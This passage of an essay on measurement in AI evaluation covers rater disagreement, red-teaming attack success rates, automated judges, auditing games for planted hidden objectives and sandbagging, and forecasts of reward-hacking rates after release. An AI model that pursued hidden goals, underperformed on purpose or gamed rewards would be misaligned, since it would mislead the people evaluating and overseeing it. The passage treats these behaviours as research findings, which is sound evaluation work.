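### Three pairs of readers and one portfolio

Moss helped produce some of the best evidence for both doubts. In *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*, Schutz and Moss (2004) studied a trial of teacher licensing in Connecticut. New English teachers submitted lesson plans, videos, students' work and their own reflections. Experienced teachers, all trained on sample portfolios, read each portfolio alone, then discussed it in pairs and agreed on a score from 1 to 4, with 2 as the pass mark.

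Three pairs of raters independently read a portfolio about a seventh-grade unit on the civil rights movement and gave it scores of 1, 3 and 4. The first pair would have denied the teacher a license, and the third thought the teaching was advanced.

Schutz and Moss found that the pairs mostly cited the same evidence and had similar ideas about good teaching. They differed over what the evidence showed overall, which Schutz and Moss call the "story". For example, the first pair took the teacher's frequent mentions of slower students as a sign of low expectations, while the other two saw concern for students who might otherwise fall behind. The evidence itself was ambiguous, so the disagreement wasn't clearly a slip, an unclear criterion or a difference of values.

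The paired readers disagreed little, partly because those who were short of time quickly adapted to each other's views. In the first pair, one reader had much less teaching experience than the other, and Schutz and Moss think this reader might have given a higher score with a more equal partner. In the third, one reader debated whether the portfolio deserved a 3 or a 4 until the other's evidence settled the question. Four of the six readers later admitted in private interviews that a different score might be right. An evaluator who saw only the agreed scores would not have known about these doubts.

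Averaging the three scores would still hide the disagreement. The average is about 2.7, a comfortable pass, but one pair in three would have failed the teacher. Schutz and Moss also argue that the usual ways of raising agreement, such as having different people score different parts, make ambiguous portfolios harder to notice. They suggest letting readers flag such portfolios, which could then go to a larger committee or prompt a request for more evidence.

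The trainers had picked this portfolio because they expected it to be hard to score. They had picked a second one as a clear example of a low score, and all three pairs gave it a 1. Two hand-picked portfolios can't show how often discussion leads to such different verdicts, but they suggest that experienced readers can tell in advance when it might.

Moss and the psychometricians could compromise by treating the whole panel as a single rater. Members can share context and argue as much as they like, and a second panel then judges the same work in the same way, without contact with the first. The level of agreement between the panels shows how far the verdict depends on who took part.

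In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review many of the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions to accept or reject, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5% of decisions, so kappa was only about 0.33.

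### Researchers grade AI attempts at their own questions

A supporter of Moss could reply that conference reviewers often lack the knowledge and time the argument requires. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar complaint about using conference reviews to evaluate AI research, and instead tried what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and had an AI agent try to answer it. The papers' own authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

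One question was whether an AI model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and full web access.

Both papers failed, with the personality paper scoring 2 ("reject") on a six-point scale and the TabPFN paper scoring 1 ("strong reject"). The agents did nearly all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments, but they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then kept refining negative results. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

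The reviewers' knowledge made their criticism specific. The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, knew from experience that these signals fail, but also saw that their failure didn't rule out others. Nguyen also recognized that the agent's alternative method was very close to two that other researchers had published. In the personality paper, David Africa noticed that the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. The training could therefore have raised the score even if it had changed little besides vocabulary.

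Finding the faults took less expertise than this suggests. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper raised many of the same problems, including the leap from a few failed signals to a general conclusion. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints and usually recommended a "weak reject", whereas the experts knew which problems were fatal. This supports Moss's view that context helps people judge how much a piece of evidence matters, though the comparison here is with an AI reviewer, not a panel of independent human experts.

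The study can't resolve the psychometric objection, because each paper had only one review, which its lead author drafted. Nobody can calculate agreement between reviewers from single reviews, or tell whether the TabPFN paper scored lower because it was worse or because Nguyen was stricter. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. In a comment not meant for the formal review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That may be a fair criticism, but another expert might have welcomed a different approach. The reviewers were also coauthors of the study, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

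Even so, other experts would probably have rejected both papers. The agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft, both papers broke the conference's page limit, and readers can check the main faults for themselves. A rerun of the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same weaknesses. The broader conclusion that AI agents can't do open-ended research is much less certain, because the study covered two questions in one field and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used.

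The coauthors also disagreed about why the agents failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early idea. As with the Connecticut portfolio, people who accepted the same facts interpreted them differently. Kirgis and colleagues sensibly reported this disagreement instead of choosing one explanation, since two cases were too few to settle it.

### Who finds a reply harmful

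Safety ratings raise a harder problem, because people can fully understand a chatbot's reply and still disagree about whether it is harmful. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to record these differences. Raters of different ages, genders and ethnic groups judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. One part of the dataset used raters from the United States only, and Pandita and colleagues took the chatbot conversations for their simulations from this part. In the other part, about 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations.

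With so many ratings, researchers can look for patterns that a panel of three would miss. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that the combination of raters' ethnicity and gender affected their safety ratings. Comparing all men with all women could therefore miss a difference that appears only within some ethnic groups.

Rastogi and colleagues (2024) extended this work to images in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. About 630 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity judged about 1,000 AI-generated images. Groups differed in how severe they thought the harm was, and these differences varied by type of harm. They also didn't match the differences that earlier studies had found for text, so evaluators can't assume that group differences measured on one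 kind of content will hold for another. The diverse raters' judgments also differed substantially from those of experts trained on a safety policy. Such experts may agree with one another because they learned the same policy, so their agreement doesn't show that the public shares the policy's values.

Group differences are easy to overstate. Suppose an evaluator compares two groups of 25 people, and individuals within each group vary in how often they call a conversation unsafe, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of

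$$15 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{25}} \approx 4.2$$

percentage points. A gap of less than about 8 points could easily be due to which 25 people happened to take part. Having them rate thousands more conversations wouldn't change that. An average also says little about any one member of a group, since people of the same age, gender and ethnicity often disagree.

### What a majority vote discards

Most evaluations reduce a reply's safety ratings to the majority's answer. A reply that 51 of 100 people call unsafe therefore gets the same label as one that all 100 call unsafe.

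The loss is greater when a harm falls mainly on a minority. Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about a community that supplies 10 of the 100 raters. Eight of those 10 find it harmful, as do 9 of the other 90. Only 17% of the panel objects, so the joke counts as safe. The chatbot could make hundreds of similar jokes and still get a perfect safety score. Reporting the 17% would be an improvement, but it matters more that 80% of the raters from that community found the joke harmful, compared with 10% of the others. The 80% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 10 people, so an evaluator who cares about it should recruit more raters from that community.

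Evaluators should report the distribution of ratings when informed raters still disagree, or when the decision doesn't depend on a majority. For example, a company might reasonably withdraw a reply that one user in ten finds threatening. For questions of fact, such as whether St John's wort interferes with the contraceptive pill, a distribution would only show how many raters knew the answer.

Distributions of ratings also contain slips. If raters press the wrong button 3% of the time, a harmless reply will appear to offend 3% of people. Evaluators can estimate the rate of slips by asking the same people to rate some replies again, since a considered objection should usually reappear, unlike most slips.

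The raters' reasons are also worth keeping. *Theory Under Construction* describes how Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky had judges write summaries of teachers' work for a national certification program. The program needed numbers, so Delandshere and Petrosky then used rubrics to turn the summaries into scores, but they found the process contrived and the scores of little use. In a safety evaluation, a one-sentence explanation from each rater could show whether those who objected to the joke found it insulting or misunderstood it.

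### Would more time, information and discussion help?

An evaluator can often find out why raters disagree by having them score the same work again under different conditions. The raters first score independently, then get more time, which should remove most slips. Next they get the relevant facts and an explanation of what each criterion means, which should resolve the dispute over "concise" and lead most raters to agree with the pharmacist. Finally they discuss the remaining disagreements and score the work again in private, so that a junior member can keep a different opinion without having to defend it.

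If the disagreement disappears before the discussion, it probably came from slips, missing knowledge or unclear criteria. If it disappears only during the discussion, the cause is harder to identify, because the raters may have learned something or just given in. A second group can help show which. Suppose one group of three settles on a score of 2 and another on 4. The raters within each group now agree, but the two groups disagree with each other, as happened in Connecticut.

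More information can also increase disagreement. Schutz and Moss describe a woman who died from gas in an apartment with towels pushed against the windows and door. Her death looks like suicide, but an accident also becomes plausible once one learns that the day was extremely cold and that friends had always found her happy. If extra evidence divides raters in this way, their first agreement was premature, and the evaluator should report both explanations.

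The raters who disagreed about the advice on religion might understand each other better after an hour's discussion and still keep their original scores. If a second group divides in much the same way, the evaluator has good reason to treat the division as a difference of values and to publish it.

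## Red-teaming, where the tester also sets the questions

Red-teamers often judge different conversations, unlike raters who all score the same reply. Each tester writes the prompts, chooses each follow-up after reading the system's answer, and in many studies also decides whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose one tester gets harmful output from system A in 30 of 100 conversations, and another gets it from system B in 12 of 100. These results don't establish that system A is less safe, because its tester may have been more skilled, picked easier topics or used a broader definition of harm.

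More conversations with the same tester won't help much. If testers differ in how often they succeed against the same system, the error variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{tester}}}{n_{\text{testers}}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attempt}}}{n_{\text{attempts}}}$$

Only the second term shrinks when a tester makes more attempts. Suppose testers succeed 20% of the time on average, but their individual long-run rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts by one tester, the standard error is about 15 points. It falls to about 5 points with ten testers making 100 attempts each, and to about 2.4 with fifty making 20 each. An evaluator who treated all 1,000 attempts as independent would report 1.3 points in every case.

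### Oral examinations in medicine

Medical examiners had this problem long before AI evaluators did. The US National Board of Medical Examiners, which tests doctors for licensing, included real patients in its first examination in 1916. *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody, 2021) describes how each candidate had 80 minutes to examine one patient, wrote up the case, and then answered an examiner's questions about the diagnosis. Candidates also briefly examined two other patients.

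By the late 1950s, studies of the Board's bedside examination had found that results correlated more with the examiner than with the candidate. Tsichlis and colleagues don't give the size of either correlation. Costs were rising too, and the Board dropped the examination in 1964 according to Tsichlis and colleagues, or in 1961 according to the Board's own report, *An Evaluation of Clinical Skills in the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2002).

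Training and written criteria can't fully standardize an examination like this. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, points out that even when examiners start from the same questions and use the same criteria, the follow-up questions depend on the examiner and the candidate's answers. A small difference early in the conversation can therefore lead to a different test. In red-teaming, a small difference in how the tester responds to a partial refusal can have the same effect.

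Many medical schools kept a similar examination called the "long case", in which a student spends 30 to 60 minutes alone with a patient and then presents the findings to examiners. Most students see different patients. *The long case and its modifications* (Ponnamperuma, Karunathilake and colleagues, 2009) reviews attempts to improve the examination. In one study, two examiners marked each student, one with a structured grid of questions and one without. Across 1,564 long cases, the grid made no significant difference to a student's chance of failing or to how often the examiners disagreed.

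Adding cases helped more than adding structure, as van der Vleuten and Schuwirth concluded about medical exams in general. One study estimated that students would need at least ten observed cases of 21 minutes each, or about 3.5 hours, to reach a reliability of 0.80. Another estimated five or six cases of 85 minutes each, or at least seven hours. This comparison is only weak evidence for using many short cases, because the shorter cases tested only how well students took a patient's history and the longer ones had to meet a stricter definition of reliability.

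One researcher disagreed, finding that a single long case predicted results in four medical disciplines well enough, except for borderline students. Ponnamperuma and colleagues point out that this exception matters a great deal because borderline students are the hardest to assess. Similarly, almost any red-teamer could identify a system that complies with every harmful request, but different testers could easily reach different verdicts on a system near the limit of what a company will accept.

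A systematic review, *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, reports that standardization or examiner training raised agreement between examiners from 0.49 to 0.82, but that reaching a reliability of 0.80 took 6 to 10 cases or examiners. Agreement between examiners who hear the same conversation doesn't account for the different questions other examiners would have asked. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, which covers German-speaking countries, accordingly recommends several examiners working independently, more questions and more time.

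### Crowdworkers who judged their own success

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), one of the first large red-teaming studies, measured several of these effects. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with AI models and try to make them say harmful things. The workers chose their own topics, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attempts and reported success in about 35% of them. The models were far weaker than today's, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but the findings about testers are still useful.

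About 50 workers made 80% of the attempts, more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Because the attempts were so uneven, the whole group averaged out differences between testers no better than about 77 equally active people would have. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful replies. Anthropic paid per set of five conversations, so some workers aimed for speed and reused one template with small changes.

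These differences did little to distort the comparison of models, because Ganguli and colleagues assigned models to workers at random and didn't tell them which one they were testing. Skilled testers therefore weren't concentrated on one model, and the main results held when the researchers adjusted for the most active and most effective workers.

Judging whether an attempt had succeeded was harder. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale as the original testers. Agreement among the three reviewers and the original tester, measured by kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester. Testers thus seem to have judged their own attempts somewhat differently from the reviewers, though this last gain was modest. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that crowdworkers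 could judge whether replies about weapons or chemistry were dangerous.

The choice of judge affected one of the study's main findings. The testers' own ratings showed no clear relationship between a model's size and how hard it was to provoke. But when an AI scoring model judged the replies, among models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies, the larger ones were harder to provoke. That evidence is partly circular, because those models had been trained to earn high scores from the same kind of scoring model.

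Red-teamers still find success hard to define. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. Some didn't know how to count a prompt that worked once and then failed, or a reply that began with a refusal and then gave harmful help. Others had received alarming instructions that turned out to be fictional. One researcher working abroad was unsure whether prompts about cannabis were harmful, because the law was different at home.

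Of the 22 practitioners interviewed, 19 studied only single prompts, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. That is a serious gap if they have to judge medical or chemical advice. But 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about company teams that hire specialists.

### What an attack success rate measures

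Red-teamers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that someone judges successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless because the rates estimate different things. A rate depends on which harmful goals the testers sample, the conditions they work under, what counts as success, and how they combine several attempts at the same goal. Two rates are comparable only if these choices match in the ways that matter for the conclusion. Otherwise, it is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

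Combining attempts can change a rate enormously. If one attempt at request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, and attempts are independent, the share of $n$ requests that succeed at least once in $K$ attempts is on average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The 89% came from the most harmful-looking of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% from a single reply. That difference alone could explain the gap. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

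They also tested one older model with harmful requests and no special method. When they counted the best of 50 replies, the success rate was 83%. In an earlier study of 17 methods, the most effective reached 88% against the same model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success of some apparently sophisticated methods comes from repeated attempts.

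How attempts are combined can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A has a 2% chance of complying with each of 100 harmful requests, while system B has a 50% chance of complying with each of 10 of them and never complies with the other 90.

| Attempts per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

System A is safer against someone who asks once and gives up, but system B is safer against someone who keeps trying. A company that reports one of these figures without the number of attempts leaves out the information readers need most.

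The choice of goals also matters, as the choice of patient does in a long case. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten "political activities" prompts in a published set of harmful requests with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. Prompts in another part of the set asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering these is helpful, but the study would have counted each answer as a successful attack. Comparing types of harm is also risky, because the prompts for one type may be harder to refuse than those for another.

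Even with identical prompts and attempts, a judge's mistakes can make equally safe systems look different. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes, the expected reported rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge correctly judges 80% of each system's replies, but on average reports a rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second if $t$ and $f$ are 0.90 and 0.30 for the first and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge's two error rates separately for each system, because overall accuracy can hide the bias.

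### Eight judges and one set of responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the success criterion matters. It reviews 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. Many of the others borrowed one from earlier work or left the decision to an automated judge.

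Wan and colleagues then applied eight automated judges from these papers to the same responses. In the main comparison, two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, each responded to 520 harmful requests under the same attack method. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The first author labeled all 1,040 responses by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

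All eight judges gave the same verdict on 89% of the responses, but successes were rare, so most of this agreement was on obvious failures. Of the 122 responses that at least one judge counted as a success, only 10 were counted as successes by all eight.

Two judges ranked the models in opposite orders. The classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed many successful attacks on Llama-3 that asked for fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool read each response without the request and often flagged Llama-3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. After correction for multiple tests, only the moderation tool's gap was statistically significant, so a researcher who relied on that tool could have confidently published a conclusion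 that was probably false.

The moderation tool's overall rate of 5.6% was close to the human figure of 4.6%, but only because its errors nearly canceled out. It missed 35 of the 48 successes the human annotator found and added 45 that the annotator had rejected. A judge can therefore produce a plausible success rate even when most of the responses it flags for developers are the wrong ones.

Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what a request asked and producing something that could cause harm, and the pirate story arguably does only the first. Results also depended on the scoring threshold. With one judge that rated responses from 1 to 5,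 the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes, but 1.3% when only a 5 did.

The human labels come from one person, who wrote the criterion after a trial round of labeling. The judges' kappas against those labels, from 0.21 to 0.81, therefore measure agreement with that person's idea of harm, and another annotator's labels might have agreed best with a different judge. Large differences between attack methods were much more reliable. All eight judges rated a second attack method as successful more often than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

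### Searching for a planted objective

In an open-ended probe, investigators may not know what kind of failure to look for. Researchers can test how well people search under these conditions by training a model to have a secret flaw and asking teams to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams independently investigate the same model, and three discovered its hidden objective.

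Three out of four is encouraging, but if these teams were a random sample of qualified teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Each team had only one try, so we can't tell how much of its result came from skill rather than access, methods or luck. The same people can't repeat the exercise either, because they already know the answer.

The exercise also couldn't show how often a team would "discover" an objective in a normal model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added normal models to a similar game. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests. The other three had harmless quirks that could arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly, missed one underperforming model and wrongly accused all three normal ones. With 80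 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two of the five right.

Someone guessing by coin flip would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time, so the first result isn't strong evidence that the team was worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a single team can't provide reliable detection rates. Still, the false accusations show why evaluators should give testers some systems without the flaw. If every system had the flaw, a tester who always reported a problem would be right every time.

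AI agents can repeat an investigation without remembering the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an agent investigate each one 16 times with each set of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary chat access and in 58% with the best additional tool. It could submit ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success. It would have done worse if it had to name a single behavior, as someone deciding whether to release a model might want.

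The agent's tools also affected which flaws it found. When it could read conversations that another automated auditor, Petri, had already held with the model, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with ordinary chat, but identified a behavior related to animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. An evaluator who used only one set of tools could have concluded that a model lacked a flaw that the other set would usually have exposed.

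The information an automated auditor has can matter as much as its tools. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives beforehand. The analysis includes a separate effect for each pair of auditor and target, because the two build the conversation together and either can change its direction. This is a sensible way to test the effect of context, but it doesn't show how much of a pair's score comes from the auditor and how much from the target.

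### Separating the tester from the system

The best way to separate the tester's effect on the results from the system's is to have several testers examine each system. Suppose both testers from the start of this section had tried both systems, with these success rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 30% | 26% |
| Tester 2 | 15% | 12% |

The original comparison, tester 1 on system A against tester 2 on system B, showed a gap of 18 points. In the full table, the systems differ by only 3 or 4 points, so most of the gap came from the testers. Because testers learn as they go, half should start with system A and half with system B. Two testers are enough to show the problem in this example, but a real evaluation would need more to estimate how much testers vary.

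Testers should also leave the final scoring to other people. They have to judge replies as they go to decide what to ask next, but raters who don't know the tester or the system can score the saved conversations later. A short note from the tester about the goal of each attempt would help these raters without telling them whether the tester thought it had worked. If models do the scoring, they should be unrelated to the systems under test. *Audit tools of the trade* used three judges from model families that included none of the auditors or targets, after the researchers' first choice of judge had often refused to grade the conversations.

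Testers need the same amount of time and the same access for every system. A system tested for a month will usually have more known failures than one tested for a week, and testers who can inspect a model's internal workings have an advantage over those who can only chat with it. Taylor and colleagues set limits in person-hours, while Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much text their agent could write. Evaluators should also keep a record of every attempt, including unsuccessful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to recalculate the success rates.

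Evaluators can use saved conversations to study one source of error at a time. Giving them to new raters measures disagreement about success, and resending the prompts to the same system measures how much results vary by chance. Sending the prompts to another system keeps the questions constant, but this comparison is unfair if the evaluator uses only the prompts that worked on the first system. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of success against each of two equally safe systems. About 100 will succeed against the first system. If the evaluator replays those 100 against the second, only about 10 will succeed, and the second system will look ten times safer. Replaying them against the first system would also produce only about 10 successes. The evaluator should therefore replay all the prompts, or rerun the successful ones on both systems.

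Replaying a long conversation is harder. If the new system answers the opening question differently, the tester's next question may no longer make sense. Evaluators can replay the opening prompts exactly, but they need a live tester to see how the conversation would continue.

Using only fixed questions would remove this difficulty, but testers could no longer ask the follow-ups that make red-teaming useful. Doctors faced a similar choice. The editorial *Beyond Measure* argues that bedside skills declined because residents no longer had to prepare for a high-stakes examination at the end of their training. The National Board returned to practical testing in 2004 and planned 10 to 12 encounters per candidate. It used actors trained to portray patients instead of real patients, so that it could standardize the cases while candidates still chose their own questions.

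## Showing that a failure exists and estimating how often it occurs

Suppose a red-teamer gets a chatbot to explain how to forge a bank statement. The transcript shows that the system can fail in this way, but not how often it does. If the system refuses the next fifty attempts, that doesn't show it will never fail this way again. Reports on AI safety can easily blur three claims that each need different evidence: that a failure is possible, that it occurs at a certain rate, and that a system has no serious failure of a certain kind.

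### Confirming a single failure

One genuine example is enough to show that a failure is possible. It is still proof even if ten other testers get only refusals, so showing this doesn't require a reliability coefficient. To check the example, other people need the full transcript, the exact version of the model, its settings and tools, and at least one successful repeat. The repeat guards against mistakes such as a mislabeled model or a faulty log.

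A failure can be real even if it doesn't recur when the prompt is repeated. If a prompt produces a failure 10% of the time, a single repeat has a 90% chance of missing it, and a tester would need 29 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Testers should therefore report how many times they repeated the prompt and how many of those repeats produced the failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a "reproducibility rate" of this kind among its standard measures.

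Someone also has to read the transcripts. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper roughly estimates that scorers looking for telltale words flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeeded, such a scorer would flag 45 of them along with 285 harmless replies, so only about 14% of its flags would be correct.

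### Checking a rate against real use

A confirmed failure is little evidence of how often that failure occurs, because red-teamers look for prompts that cause failures. To estimate a rate, evaluators need a sample that resembles the use in question, and they need to state clearly what they counted.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an old model. For four of 328 prompts (1.2%, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 3.1%), the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, and users receive individual responses. If each of the four prompts produced at least one harmful response, readers can tell only that the total was between 4 and 20 out of 1,640.

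The best test of an estimated rate is to compare it with the rate observed after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports such a test. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur after release. Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

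The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training without doing the task as intended. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Overall, the method was no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

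The comparison can't show that the rates are right, because the same AI graders labeled both the simulated and the real conversations. If the graders missed half the cases in each set, the prediction would look accurate but both rates would be too low.

### What a clean test shows

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

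$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. The rule works for more than about 30 trials. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so if a system fails on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.6%. A system that received a million similar requests a day could still fail on more than 5,000 of them.

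No number of trials without a failure brings the upper limit on the failure rate to zero, so an evaluator can claim only that failures are rarer than some stated rate. For example, Williams and colleagues predicted before checking that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the 3/n rule, supporting such a claim takes about 100,000 conversations without that behavior, inspected by a method that would recognize it.

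Kaur asks how much a clean test should change someone's mind. Suppose the system has either an elevated failure rate, $p_1$, or an acceptable one, $p_0$. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean test is under each:

$$\Lambda = \frac{(1-p_1)^n}{(1-p_0)^n} = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.594/0.771, or about 0.77. Someone who started with even odds would lower the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to about 44%.

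The same test is much more informative about common failures. The table shows Kaur's figures for three elevated rates, each compared with an acceptable rate half as high.

| Elevated rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds to 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 13,862 | 92,097 |

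The last column would suit a regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. But "acceptable" in the first row still means one failure in 200 prompts. The 138 clean prompts are evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, which may not be very reassuring if the failure is serious.

Finding one failure proves that a system can fail, but it can also make a higher failure rate less likely. In 520 prompts, a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average, and a rate of 0.5% would produce two or three. Finding exactly one therefore reduces the odds of the 1% rate, relative to the 0.5% rate, to about a seventh of what they were.

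These figures all assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts often aren't independent because their writers reuse templates. If a system refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, a benchmark's effective sample size is only about 29% of its number of prompts. The 520 prompts would then count as roughly 150 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise to about 2%.

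The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries, so a benchmark run with no failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate for ordinary users. The finding doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use.

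### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

A more discriminating procedure can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a procedure produces a failure in an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. If the procedure finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then cuts the odds that a system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. Getting the same reduction from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 90% of acceptable systems, an unsuccessful attempt leaves the odds unchanged. Both campaigns have the same attack success rate against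 unsafe systems, so an evaluator can't tell from that rate alone which one they have run.

Evaluators can measure $q_1$ on models with planted flaws and $q_0$ on normal ones. The AuditBench agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access. At that rate, an investigation that finds nothing would lower the odds of a hidden behavior by only about a third, even if the agent never reported one in a normal model. The evidence is weaker still if the system under test is better at recognizing a test than the models with planted flaws are.

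Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would require a different tester to start again without the first tester's notes.

### Estimating how many failures a team missed

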